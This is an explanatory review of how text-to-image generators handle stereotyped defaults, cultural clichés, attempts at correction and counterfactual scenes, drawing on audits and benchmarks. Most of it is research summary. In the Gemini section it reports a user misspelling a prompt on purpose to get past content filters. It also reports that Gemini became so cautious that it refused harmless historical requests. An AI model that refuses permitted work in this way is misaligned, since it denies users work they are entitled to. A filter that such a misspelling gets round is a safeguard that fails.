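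A revision should of course mention different things for different countries, so Urman and colleagues also checked whether the same few words kept recurring. They looked for words that a system often added for one country and seldom for others. The cultural flattening score is the average of two shares:

$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{prevalence} + \text{spread}}{2}$$

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the country, and spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words. The German, French and Italian versions of Switzerland all scored above 0.48. For the Swiss and Nordic contexts, prevalence was only 15% to 22%, but spread was 77% to 96%. Nearly any Swiss scene could include the Alps, snow or a chalet.

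The lists for other countries are just as familiar. Images for Finland showed snow, pine and birch, even when the prompts were about advertising or family life. Those for Egypt showed pyramids and a sphinx, those for Saudi Arabia desert and palms, and those for Mexico sombreros, cacti and tacos. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest flattening scores, so this kind of stereotyping does not simply separate Western countries from the rest. The ranking also depends on the formula. In a plain average, a very high spread can make up for a low prevalence, although Urman and colleagues define flattening as a combination of both.

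These scores describe text, and an image model might add the same clichés even when given the original prompt. Urman and colleagues therefore tested two open models that have no revision step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. Each model drew pictures from the original prompts and from GPT-Image-1.5's revisions, with all other settings the same. The test used only English prompts for Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. A vision-language model described every picture, and the researchers compared the words in the descriptions. The table gives the percentage of pictures whose description contained each word.

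| Country and word | FLUX.2-dev, original | FLUX.2-dev, revised | SDXL Lightning, original | SDXL Lightning, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: "jack", as in Union Jack | 11.7 | 39.8 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| UK: "decker", as in double-decker | 5.5 | 16.1 | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| Australia: "desert" | 0.0 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| Australia: "arid" | 2.6 | 13.6 | 2.2 | 11.4 |

Only the prompt text changed, so the revisions caused these differences. The pictures' flattening score also rose by about 16% on average in each model. India was a partial exception because both image models drew bindis, dhotis or other Indian markers even from the original prompts. The revisions mainly added different markers, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

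The test shows that image models draw the clichés a revision inserts, but not how GPT-Image-1.5's own image model would have handled the original prompts. To see whether the result held outside English-speaking countries, Urman and colleagues repeated the test for Switzerland. They compared a translated prompt, an English prompt with "in Switzerland", and a revision of the English prompt. The revision added lederhosen and fondue, while translation alone did not.

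For the commercial systems, the evidence is only correlational. Countries that changed the revised prompts more also tended to change the pictures more, with a rank correlation of 0.50 for Imagen 4 and just under 0.30 for the two OpenAI systems. Urman and colleagues also compared the 20 most distinctive words in the descriptions of each country's pictures with the 20 most distinctive words in the revised prompts. On average, 33% to 46% of the words matched, depending on the system. Many of the others may have come from the image models' own learned priors.

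## Can the defaults be corrected, and what should replace them?

When a prompt $y$ leaves a detail $a$ open, such as a nurse's sex, the model fills it in using the probabilities $p(a \mid y)$ from its learned prior. Any remedy for a stereotyped default has to change what the model draws in these cases.

A user who writes "a male nurse" settles $a$ directly. A provider can also add "male" or "female" to the prompt without telling the user, picking the word at random with chosen probabilities $q(a)$. The probability of a picture $x$ is then

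$$p_{\text{new}}(x \mid y) = \sum_a q(a)\,p(x \mid a, y)$$

Adding words to the prompt does not change $p(x \mid a, y)$, which covers everything else the model associates with a male nurse or a Japanese engineer. Fine-tuning changes the weights to move the model's $p(a \mid y)$ towards the target $q(a)$. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and pushes each picture towards a chosen $a$ during denoising. Unless users specify the detail themselves, someone has to choose $q$.

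### Asking for diversity in the prompt

Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, tested whether users can correct the defaults by changing the prompt. Five models drew athletes, CEOs, nurses, software engineers and teachers from neutral prompts such as "A CEO in an office". A second version of each prompt added "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch" and a request to avoid stereotypes. Each model drew ten pictures per version, and people labelled the apparent gender and race.

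Raza and colleagues conclude that Imagen 4 and SDXL Turbo diversified strongly, DALL·E 3 responded little, and Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, producing uniform pictures. These differences are less clear in their own figures, averaged here over the five occupations. The race shares count only people labelled Asian, Black or white.

| Model | Women, neutral prompt | Women, diversity prompt | White, neutral prompt | White, diversity prompt |
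|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 58% | 84% | 66% | 8% |
| SDXL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% | 82% | 68% | 8% |
| DALL·E 3 | 64% | 72% | 4% | 16% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 76% | 42% |

With the diversity prompt, Imagen 4, SDXL Turbo and Grok-2 Image all produced about 80% women and almost no white people. Every nurse, software engineer and athlete from SDXL Turbo looked Black, and every teacher looked Asian. The model started to mix women and men among CEOs and software engineers, but it mostly replaced one racially uniform group with another.

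The prompt's wording may be part of the problem. The model generates each picture separately from the same prompt, so it can't vary them as a set. If the word "diversity" pulls one picture towards a Black woman, it will tend to pull the others the same way. To get a mix, the wording has to differ from picture to picture.

DALL·E 3 drew mostly Asian people even from the neutral prompts. Its prompt revision may have added such details to these prompts before they reached the image model. With ten pictures per prompt, the margin of error is up to 31 percentage points, so the figures for any single occupation are rough.

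### A second stereotype behind the first

Naming a specific detail in the prompt works better than asking for diversity in general, but it can introduce a new stereotype. In *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), de Groote and Riccio watched ten artists work with Stable Diffusion 3. Each artist described a person or scene that they expected the model to get wrong, then had up to ten attempts to generate it.

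One artist asked for a female AI researcher and kept getting polished white women who seemed to be posing for an advertisement. When she added "Japanese", the woman's appearance changed, but it was also now dark outside the bright office, which the artist linked to a stereotype about overwork in Japan. Another artist asked for a café owner in Turin, tired after a long shift. The women often smiled and posed anyway when the prompt included "blonde", but were unsmiling and busy when it included "Gambian" or "Latin American".

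De Groote and Riccio call these effects secondary biases. The formula predicts them if the added word changes only $a$, because the model associates a Japanese researcher with a setting as well as a face. The evidence is still limited. Each artist made only a few pictures, and the platform started afresh every time, so the dark window could be chance. A proper test would require many pictures from each wording.

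A word added to a prompt to describe one person can change other parts of the image. In an example from OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, adding "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading a newspaper in a park also changed the blurred background. In another, the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. Calling the guitarist Asian made the violinist look Asian too, which is a failure of attribute binding, but calling him African did not affect her.

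Sometimes an explicit request fails, as Dai and colleagues also found with Qwen-Image. An artist who wanted a picture of a gay man kept getting muscular, half-naked figures, even after asking for other body types and for clothes. The artists often got closer to what they wanted by rewording their prompts, but this took a lot of trial and error.

### Words that the provider adds

Providers can spare users this work by adding the details themselves. OpenAI began doing so in July 2022 with DALL·E 2. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique applied when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users became 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate or explain the technique.

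Within days, users worked out that OpenAI was adding words to their DALL-E 2 prompts. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes how Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got a picture of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". The obvious explanation is that OpenAI had added the word to the end of the prompt and the model drew it as the sign's text. A spokesperson then confirmed that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population".

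Choosing the word at random for each picture avoids the uniform results of a fixed diversity instruction, but it also hides the choice from the user. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that this secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge the models, and Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the fix "a sticking plaster".

In 2023, OpenAI used a language model to correct DALL·E 3's defaults by rewriting vague prompts into detailed ones. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reported that the model's hidden instructions were to specify gender and race in an unbiased way, especially for professions. Early versions sometimes overcorrected, adding people to scenes that had none or giving human features to things that weren't human.

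OpenAI compared six versions of this system on an internal test of how closely the rewritten prompts matched its guidelines. The scores are useful only for comparing the versions with one another. Tuning the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewriting step with a language model fine-tuned for the purpose raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0 because of trade-offs in speed, performance and user experience.

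### Gemini's pictures of historical people

In February 2024 Google launched image generation in its Gemini app, built on the diffusion model Imagen 2. About three weeks later it stopped the app from drawing people. According to AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, pictures circulating on social media showed a Black woman as a US founding father, and Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. AP could not verify the prompts. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* traced the soldier images to a user who asked for a "1943 German Solidier", misspelled on purpose to get past Gemini's content filters.

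Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for Search, gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because a user who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning did not account for prompts that should clearly not produce a range, and over time the model became so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Gemini refused to draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square when AP tested it.

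Google replaced $p(a \mid y)$ with a broader distribution regardless of why the original was narrow. The narrow distribution reflects a stereotype for "a software engineer" but mostly reflects history for "a German soldier in 1943". A system that broadens the distribution whenever the prompt doesn't mention race treats both cases the same way.

It is less clear which component failed. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* blamed the automatic rewriting of prompts, while Raghavan mentioned only "tuning", which could also mean changes to the model's weights. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it in time.

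Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff that NPR (2024) reviewed. He promised updated product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing. Gemini resumed generating images of people that August with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets and "clear product principles". The announcement does not explain whom Gemini should draw when a prompt doesn't specify.

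### Changing the weights or the sampling

Correcting the model itself could avoid some of the problems with adding words to prompts. The most direct approach is to train on a different mix of pictures. Adobe, for example, paid photographers to take thousands of pictures for its Firefly generator, according to Platformer. But the captions matter as much as the pictures. Seshadri and colleagues found that captions usually state the sex of female mechanics, so extra pictures of them may help the model draw "a female mechanic" while still leaving it to draw a man for "a mechanic".

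Fine-tuning towards a target needs a different kind of loss from ordinary training. The usual loss scores one picture at a time, and no single picture of a female nurse is wrong. The training program therefore has to generate a batch, label the people, compare their shares with the target, and adjust the weights so that fewer pictures show the overrepresented group. If the labelling program mistakes many generated women for men, as DeepFace may have done in the audit by Gupta and Brown, the trained model will generate more women than the target calls for. Raza and colleagues also list worse picture quality and less variety among the risks reported in earlier work on such methods.

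Steering works during generation. In its simplest form, the sampler adds a second push to the guided prediction $\tilde\epsilon$:

$$\tilde\epsilon_{\text{steered}} = \tilde\epsilon + s_a\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,a) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr)$$

Here $a$ is a short text such as "female person", which the program picks for each picture with probability $q(a)$, and $s_a$ sets the strength of the push. The default remains if $s_a$ is too small, while too large a value distorts the rest of the picture. Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich and colleagues proposed alongside their audit of Stable Diffusion, works this way. It needs no retraining, but it needs access to the sampler and an extra prediction from the network at each step.

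OpenAI has used a related technique in a commercial product, though not against stereotypes. DALL·E 3 sometimes produced sexualised pictures, especially of women, from innocent prompts. When a classifier flagged such a picture, the system ran the prompt again, using the classifier during sampling to steer the new picture away from content it would flag. Together with OpenAI's other safeguards, this reduced the rate to 0.7% on prompts chosen to provoke the problem. A classifier can't detect a stereotyped default in a single picture in the same way, so a product would have to steer some requests and leave others alone.

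### What OpenAI has published about its defaults

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) has the most detailed figures. OpenAI gave DALL·E 3 and the new GPT-4o generator vague prompts such as "a doctor" and generated 20 images from each. The first five rows of the table cover prompts for a single person.

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| People who looked male | 86% | 79% |
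| People who looked white | 90% | 67% |
| People with light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that produced both men and women | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Match with the expected group where history or the prompt implies one | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o did better on every measure, but its defaults for gender were still strong, and 54% of prompts produced people of only one sex. If 21% of the people had looked female for every prompt, the chance that all 20 pictures for a prompt showed men would have been $0.79^{20}$, or about 1%, and nearly every prompt would have produced both sexes.

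The last row comes from a test for the kind of error Gemini made, with prompts such as "The founding fathers". GPT-4o's gains in variety did not lower this score.

The figures for DALL·E 3 also show how much an audit's results depend on its set-up. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the model tended to draw people who looked white, female and young. In the 2025 test, 86% looked male. In the pictures that Raza and colleagues collected that year, 64% were women and only 4% were white. The prompts differed, and the instructions for rewriting them may have differed too.

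More recent disclosures are much less detailed. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes tests with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, such as violent or sexual ones, but has no figures on whom the model draws by default. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, breaks its results into nine categories, including hate, self-harm and extremism, but again reports nothing about the representation of people. The "hate" category concerns requests for hateful pictures, so a model could do perfectly there and still draw every CEO as a white man. These cards therefore don't show whether the improvement of 2025 has continued, and the evidence on the newer models comes from outsiders such as Dai and colleagues.

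### Which mix should replace the default?

Few people defend the pictures of Black and Asian Nazi soldiers. It is harder to decide what a model should show for prompts like "a doctor", which many different people would fit. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its data did not imply a single correct balance.

One option is to match real statistics. A set of pictures gives an accurate impression of the world only if its proportions are accurate. Anyone can also check the developer's work against published figures, so the target doesn't depend on the developer's preferences. This was also the most popular choice among the people Sim and colleagues asked. But someone still has to choose which population to match. OpenAI based its weights for DALL·E 2 on the world population, about half of whom are women, so for the prompt "firefighter" the weights match the world population rather than the profession.

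One argument for equal shares is that today's workforce partly reflects whom employers turned away in the past, so a generator that copies it repeats that exclusion in new pictures. Also, someone who prompts for "a doctor" wants an example rather than a representative sample, and a woman is as good an example as a man. If all groups appear equally often, no group becomes the exception that users have to name. The main difficulty is that equal shares depend on which groups are listed. OpenAI's 2025 test used seven racial categories, and Raza and colleagues used three. Equal shares would make 14% of doctors Black on the first list and 33% on the second, and neither list has a category for Indigenous people. Equal shares can also mislead anyone who takes the pictures as evidence of who works in a profession.

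Both targets apply the same rule to every user, although a teacher in Lagos and a teacher in Oslo probably have different classrooms in mind. A system could instead follow context, since the prompt's place, period and language, and the earlier conversation, often indicate what the user means. This would have prevented Gemini's historical errors. Raghavan endorsed the principle for prompts with a cultural or historical setting, and OpenAI has said that it eventually aims to produce pictures better suited to the user's location. But guessing what people want from where they live is itself a kind of stereotyping. Many residents of Oslo are not white, and a system that draws only white teachers for them has replaced one default with another. Platformer expected chatbots to use what they remember about users in this way, and predicted that people would increasingly see what they already want to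 see, "for better and for worse".

The remaining option is to ask the user. Only they know whether a picture of a nurse is for a hospital's recruitment poster or a portrait of a grandmother, and asking lets them make a choice that the generator would otherwise make without telling them. The provider also does not have to pick one target for the whole world. But every prompt leaves many details open, from the light to the country, as Hutchinson and colleagues pointed out. A generator that asked about all of them would be unusable, and one that asked only about race and sex would raise these subjects with people who just wanted a picture of someone walking a dog. There is also often no user to ask when software calls an image model automatically.

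Showing several different pictures is an easier way to ask users what they want, because they can pick one. This would work only if the pictures differed substantially, and changing only the starting noise won't achieve that when the model has a strong default. The provider would have to vary the prompt's wording or steer each picture separately, and would still have to decide which features to vary.

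## How well do generators draw scenes that contradict ordinary experience?

A model's learned prior can override the prompt, as Dai and colleagues found with stereotypes of people. The same happens with animals, objects and physical laws. For example, a clock may show ten past ten whatever time the prompt specifies, or a wine glass may be only partly full when the prompt asks for one filled to the brim.

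Generators tend to handle impossible subjects that artists often depict better than prompts that change a familiar object, swap the roles in a familiar scene or alter a law of nature. Dragons don't exist, but paintings, book covers and game art are full of them, so a model learns to draw a dragon much as it learns to draw a horse. Castles in the clouds are similar. A cube-shaped soccer ball, by contrast, would be easy to make, but nearly every picture of a soccer ball shows a round one.

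### Strange places and strange objects

*Echo-4o* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Imagine-Bench, a set of 270 prompts for fantastical images. Some put an ordinary thing in an impossible place, such as a train in the clouds. Others change an object's color, size or material, as in a white banana, a palm-sized giraffe or a crystal tomato. The rest combine several objects. The benchmark has no separate category for fantasy subjects such as dragons and castles.

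GPT-4o writes a checklist for each prompt. GPT-4.1 then rates the picture from 0 to 10 on how well it shows the fantastic element ($F$), whether the object is still recognisable ($I$), and how good it looks ($A$):

$$\text{score} = 0.8\,\min(F, I) + 0.2\,A$$

Taking the smaller of $F$ and $I$ prevents an attractive but ordinary picture from scoring well. If the prompt asks for a cube-shaped ball and the model draws a flawless round one, the ratings might be 0, 10 and 9, for a total of 1.8.

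| Model | Impossible place | Changed property | Changed material or hybrid | Several objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.06 | 4.46 | 4.12 | 3.49 | 4.30 |
| SDXL | 6.32 | 4.42 | 4.93 | 4.50 | 4.97 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 7.13 | 5.68 | 6.38 | 5.24 | 6.06 |
| BAGEL | 6.93 | 5.37 | 6.50 | 6.41 | 6.20 |
| OmniGen2 | 7.45 | 5.28 | 6.29 | 6.31 | 6.22 |
| Echo-4o | 8.75 | 7.18 | 7.52 | 8.06 | 7.80 |
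| GPT-4o | 9.18 | 8.54 | 8.57 | 7.98 | 8.56 |

All 13 models tested scored higher on objects in impossible places than on objects with changed properties, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. To draw a train in the clouds, a model only has to put an ordinary train and ordinary clouds in the same picture, but to draw a cube-shaped ball, it has to change the ball itself. In examples from the weaker models, a pineapple kept its usual shape and the Golden Gate Bridge stayed red.

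OpenAI's models wrote the checklists and gave the ratings, so GPT-4o's lead may be somewhat inflated. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned BAGEL on about 180,000 pictures from GPT-4o, 38,000 of them surreal. The resulting model, Echo-4o, scored 7.80, up from BAGEL's 6.20, which suggests that a lack of surreal pictures in training was part of the problem. However, the surreal training prompts came from the same categories as the benchmark, and the other 140,000 pictures may also have helped.

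### The horse riding an astronaut

In April 2022 OpenAI promoted DALL·E 2 with a picture of an astronaut riding a horse. Soon afterwards, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, gave the system 14 captions designed to be hard and generated ten pictures for each. For five captions, at least one picture was entirely right, but no caption produced ten correct pictures. One caption described someone paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter. All ten pictures showed a pizza and a coin, and most of the pizzas were small, but no coin was as big as a pizza.

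Google's Imagen followed a month later. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* included the reversed prompt, "A horse riding an astronaut", in the DrawBench benchmark as an example of a conflicting interaction between objects. Marcus pointed out in his 2022 essay *Horse rides astronaut* that all four of Imagen's attempts failed, as did four from another model.

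Behnam Neyshabur, a Google researcher, then got Imagen to draw the scene by wording the request differently. Marcus concluded that the image network could draw it and that the weakness was in connecting language to pictures. He also thought this ruled out the explanation that Imagen's prior for riders and horses was too strong. That doesn't follow, because a prior only makes some pictures more likely than others, and a more explicit description can outweigh it. "A horse riding an astronaut" has the same words as the caption of the familiar picture, so it does little to outweigh the prior.

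Prompt revision later spelled the scene out in more detail. According to *DEsignBench* (2023), DALL·E 3's expanded prompt had the horse "sitting on top of an astronaut's back". In a later post, *It's like déjà vu all over again*, Marcus said he still needed several rounds with Gemini before one picture out of three was right.

### Relations between two things

In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) wrote 75 prompts by combining 15 relations, such as "in", "under" and "helping", with randomly chosen objects and characters. DALL·E 2 drew 18 pictures for each prompt, and 169 people marked the ones that matched. On average, they marked 22% of the pictures as matching, and no relation had a rate reliably above 50%.

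The result depended heavily on which things the prompt related. People accepted 87% of the pictures of "a child touching a bowl" but only 11% of those of "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL·E 2 also drew a spoon in a cup easily, but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman suggest that it succeeded because it had seen many similar pictures, not because it grasped the relation. They paired objects at random, which made many of the prompts unusual, so the success rate on the relations people usually ask for is probably higher than 22%.

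DALL·E 3 did much better on nearly the same prompts. Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, made sure the model received each prompt as they wrote it, though they had to change 25 of the 75 because of OpenAI's content rules. Acceptance rose for every relation, and for "in", "on" and "near" it was above 80%, compared with less than 40% for DALL·E 2.

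Fu and colleagues then reversed 30 of their prompts, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". People accepted significantly fewer of the reversed pictures, even with the style setting that worked best for reversed prompts. Acceptance fell most for "chasing", "on" and "in". It hardly changed for "near" and "touching", as expected, since reversing them leaves the meaning the same.

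Fu and colleagues also checked whether less plausible prompts produced worse pictures, using the probability that the language model GPT-3 assigned to each prompt as the measure of plausibility. The rank correlation between this probability and acceptance was only 0.09, which they report as statistically significant over 600 pictures. But those pictures came from 60 prompts, and pictures from the same prompt share the same probability, so the evidence for a link is weak. A sentence's probability under a language model may also be a poor guide to how often photographs show the scene.

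### When the familiar version is very common

Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested reversals more directly. Their benchmark, RoleBench, has a familiar and a reversed version of ten actions, such as chasing, riding and feeding. Five models generated 800 images each. The researchers calculated each image's VQAScore against both the familiar and the reversed wording. The table shows how many points higher the familiar wording scored.

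| Model | Pictures from familiar prompts | Pictures from reversed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 26.3 | 23.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.3 | 17.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 33.6 | 20.9 |
| AuraFlow2 | 23.6 | 10.1 |
| DALL·E 3 | 27.7 | 16.0 |

If the models followed the reversed prompts and VQAScore were unbiased, the numbers in the last column would be negative. Instead, the pictures fit the familiar scene better for all five models. VQAScore may favour familiar wording whatever the picture shows, but this bias would raise both columns and largely cancel out in the difference between them. That difference is 12 to 14 points for four of the models but only 3 for SDXL, so by this measure reversing the prompt hardly changed SDXL's pictures. Malakouti and Kovashka note that VQAScore is not good at judging the direction of an action, so the true effect of reversing the prompt may be larger.

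Rarity alone doesn't seem to explain the failures. The models failed on a mouse chasing a cat but could draw a mouse chasing a boy, although both scenes are rare. The difference may be that cats chasing mice are very common in pictures, while boys chasing mice are not. The researchers then fine-tuned SDXL on scenes such as a mouse chasing a boy and a girl chasing a cat, none of which was the target scene. The figure for reversed prompts fell from 23.1 to 7.9, so the prior for the familiar version weakened but did not disappear.

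In FineGRAIN, too, the five open models did far worse on reversed roles than on surreal scenes.

### Altering the laws of nature

The largest test of counterfactual scenes is CF-World, which Lei, Pu and colleagues published in June 2026 in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which learns to expect food whenever the farmer comes, until one day the farmer kills it.

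CF-World has 1,092 scenarios based on laws of physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, most of them taught in middle school. Each scenario has three prompts. The factual prompt describes a scene under the normal law. The explicit prompt alters the law and describes the result, while the implicit prompt gives only the altered law, so the system has to work out the result. For gravity, the prompts might describe a ball falling to the floor, a ball resting on the ceiling because gravity points upwards, and a ball in a room where gravity points upwards.

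Gemini 3 Pro wrote the candidate scenarios. Five of the researchers reviewed 3,000 of them and kept the 36% that at least two reviewers approved. They rejected the others mainly because the outcome would be visually ambiguous or the required deduction had problems.

Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the questions used to score each picture. The question about the altered law itself has a weight of 12 to 16, while questions about whether the rest of the scene is consistent total 7 to 9 and those about image quality total 1 to 3. A VLM judge answers each question with a number from 0 to 1, and the picture's score is the weighted average. A picture with perfect image quality can therefore score up to about 0.14 even if it ignores the altered law throughout.

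Two judges, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B, separately scored pictures from 14 systems. BAGEL-CoT in the table is BAGEL with a reasoning step, which raised its scores.

| System | Gemini: factual | Gemini: explicit | Gemini: implicit | Qwen: factual | Qwen: explicit | Qwen: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
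| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Nano Banana | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Z-Image | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
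| Lumina-DiMOO | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Show-o2 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Every system did worse on explicit prompts than on factual ones, and worse still on implicit ones. The four commercial products, which ranked highest, kept at least two thirds of their factual score on explicit prompts, while the open models kept about 30% to 58%. Lei and colleagues did not test OpenAI's 2026 models, GPT-Image-2 and GPT-Image-2.5, so the best current systems may do better.

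The judges were less reliable than people but still useful. Two people rated 1,000 pictures from Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2-dev, and their ratings agreed with a kappa of 0.85, weighted to count large disagreements more heavily. The kappa between their average rating and the judge's rating was 0.76 for Qwen and 0.71 for Gemini. Gemini's ratings were much closer to people's on Nano Banana Pro's pictures (0.84) than on FLUX.2-dev's (0.58).

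In early tests, Qwen gave high scores to pictures that still looked ordinary, much like the scorers that favour typical pictures. Lei and colleagues therefore prompted Qwen, but not Gemini, to look for flaws. The two judges' scores are not directly comparable, but they rank the 14 systems on explicit prompts in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.94).

### Rules, rare pairs and renamed objects

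Lei and colleagues ran three smaller experiments on the ten open models to find which part of the task causes trouble. One used 198 prompts, based on 33 rules, with simple symbolic elements so that a model would need little drawing skill. Some prompts used the real rule and others changed it, for example by making gravity point to the left.

The models did poorly even on the real rules, averaging 0.38, and altering the rules lowered the average only to 0.33. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both. The models may therefore struggle with altered rules largely because they struggle to apply any rule. A model can draw a falling apple because its training data included many, without being able to apply a rule about falling.

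In another experiment, the researchers took 113 pairs of things that rarely appear together and matched each with a common pair. The average score fell from about 0.97 for common pairs to 0.85 for rare ones, and no model scored below 0.80 on the rare pairs. Open models can usually put two unrelated things in one picture. These scores can't be compared directly with those for rules, since the questions and scoring differ, but the gap between the two sets of scores is very large.

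In the last experiment, Lei and colleagues reworded the explicit prompts, replacing the name of the target object or property with a description but keeping the altered law. The idea is that a name such as "soccer ball" calls up the usual picture more strongly than a description does. All ten models improved, but by only 0.04 on average. FLUX.2-dev gained the most, going from 0.42 to 0.51.

The smaller gains may be noise. Four models besides Janus-Pro-7B gained only 0.02, and when the researchers repeated the main test with five seeds, the standard deviation of a model's explicit score was between 0.005 and 0.023. Lei and colleagues also propose that names mislead diffusion models more than unified models, in which the prior would be built in more deeply. Their results hardly support this, since Show-o2, a unified model, gained 0.06, while the diffusion models SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image gained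 0.02 each.

### Do stronger priors make a model worse at this?

Lei and colleagues argue that better models may be more trapped by what they have learned. They call this "prior lock-in", and their main example is Qwen-Image, which did well on factual prompts but lost much of its score on explicit ones. To compare models, they use the prior resistance rate, calculated from the average explicit score $S_2$ and the average factual score $S_1$:

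$$\text{PRR} = \frac{S_2}{\sqrt{S_1}}$$

This formula penalises a high factual score. If two models draw counterfactual scenes equally well, both scoring 0.40 on explicit prompts, the one with a factual score of 0.64 has a PRR of 0.50 and the one with a perfect factual score has a PRR of 0.40.

However, models that are better at ordinary scenes are usually better at counterfactual ones too. Across the 14 systems, the rank correlation between factual and explicit scores is 0.99 with Gemini as the judge and 0.89 with Qwen. Without the commercial systems, which lead on everything, the correlations among the ten open models are still 0.98 and 0.70.

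Part of this correlation comes from the scoring. If a picture for the factual prompt scores below 0.5, the program sets the explicit and implicit scores for that scenario to zero. The rule prevents a model from getting credit for a strange picture when it can't draw the ordinary scene, but it lowers the weakest models' scores the most.

The rule probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If a quarter of Show-o2's factual pictures fell below the threshold, its explicit score of 0.25 would correspond to 0.33 on the remaining scenarios, still less than half of Nano Banana Pro's 0.76. Lei and colleagues don't report how many scenarios each model lost this way, so the exact effect is unknown.

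The main evidence for prior lock-in is one comparison. With Qwen as the judge and five seeds, Qwen-Image scored higher than FLUX.2-dev on factual prompts (0.837 to 0.815) but lower on explicit ones (0.338 to 0.425). With Gemini as the judge, FLUX.2-dev scored higher on both, and no model with a lower factual score than Qwen-Image had a higher PRR than Qwen-Image.

RoleBench gives little support to the claim either. Its two largest models, AuraFlow2 and DALL·E 3, had the lowest figures for reversed prompts in the table above, although the larger models had no consistent advantage on narrower questions about orientation and pose.

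The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a given model's strong association between certain things can make it harder for that model to draw them in a different arrangement, as with the cat and the mouse. A better model may have stronger associations of this kind, but it also tends to follow the prompt more closely, and in these tests following the prompt usually seems to have mattered more.

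### Counterfactual pictures that people rejected

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) studies a different problem, but it shows how often Gemini, a recent commercial system, failed to draw scenes that contradict ordinary experience. The researchers used Gemini to edit ordinary pictures, for example to give a bird three legs or make a stop sign diamond-shaped, so that they could test whether vision models rely on the picture or on what they learned in training.

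Two people checked every picture without knowing what it was meant to show. The researchers kept a picture only if both people chose the intended answer and found the quality good enough.

| What the edit changed | Candidates | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 192 | 64% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 128 | 62% |
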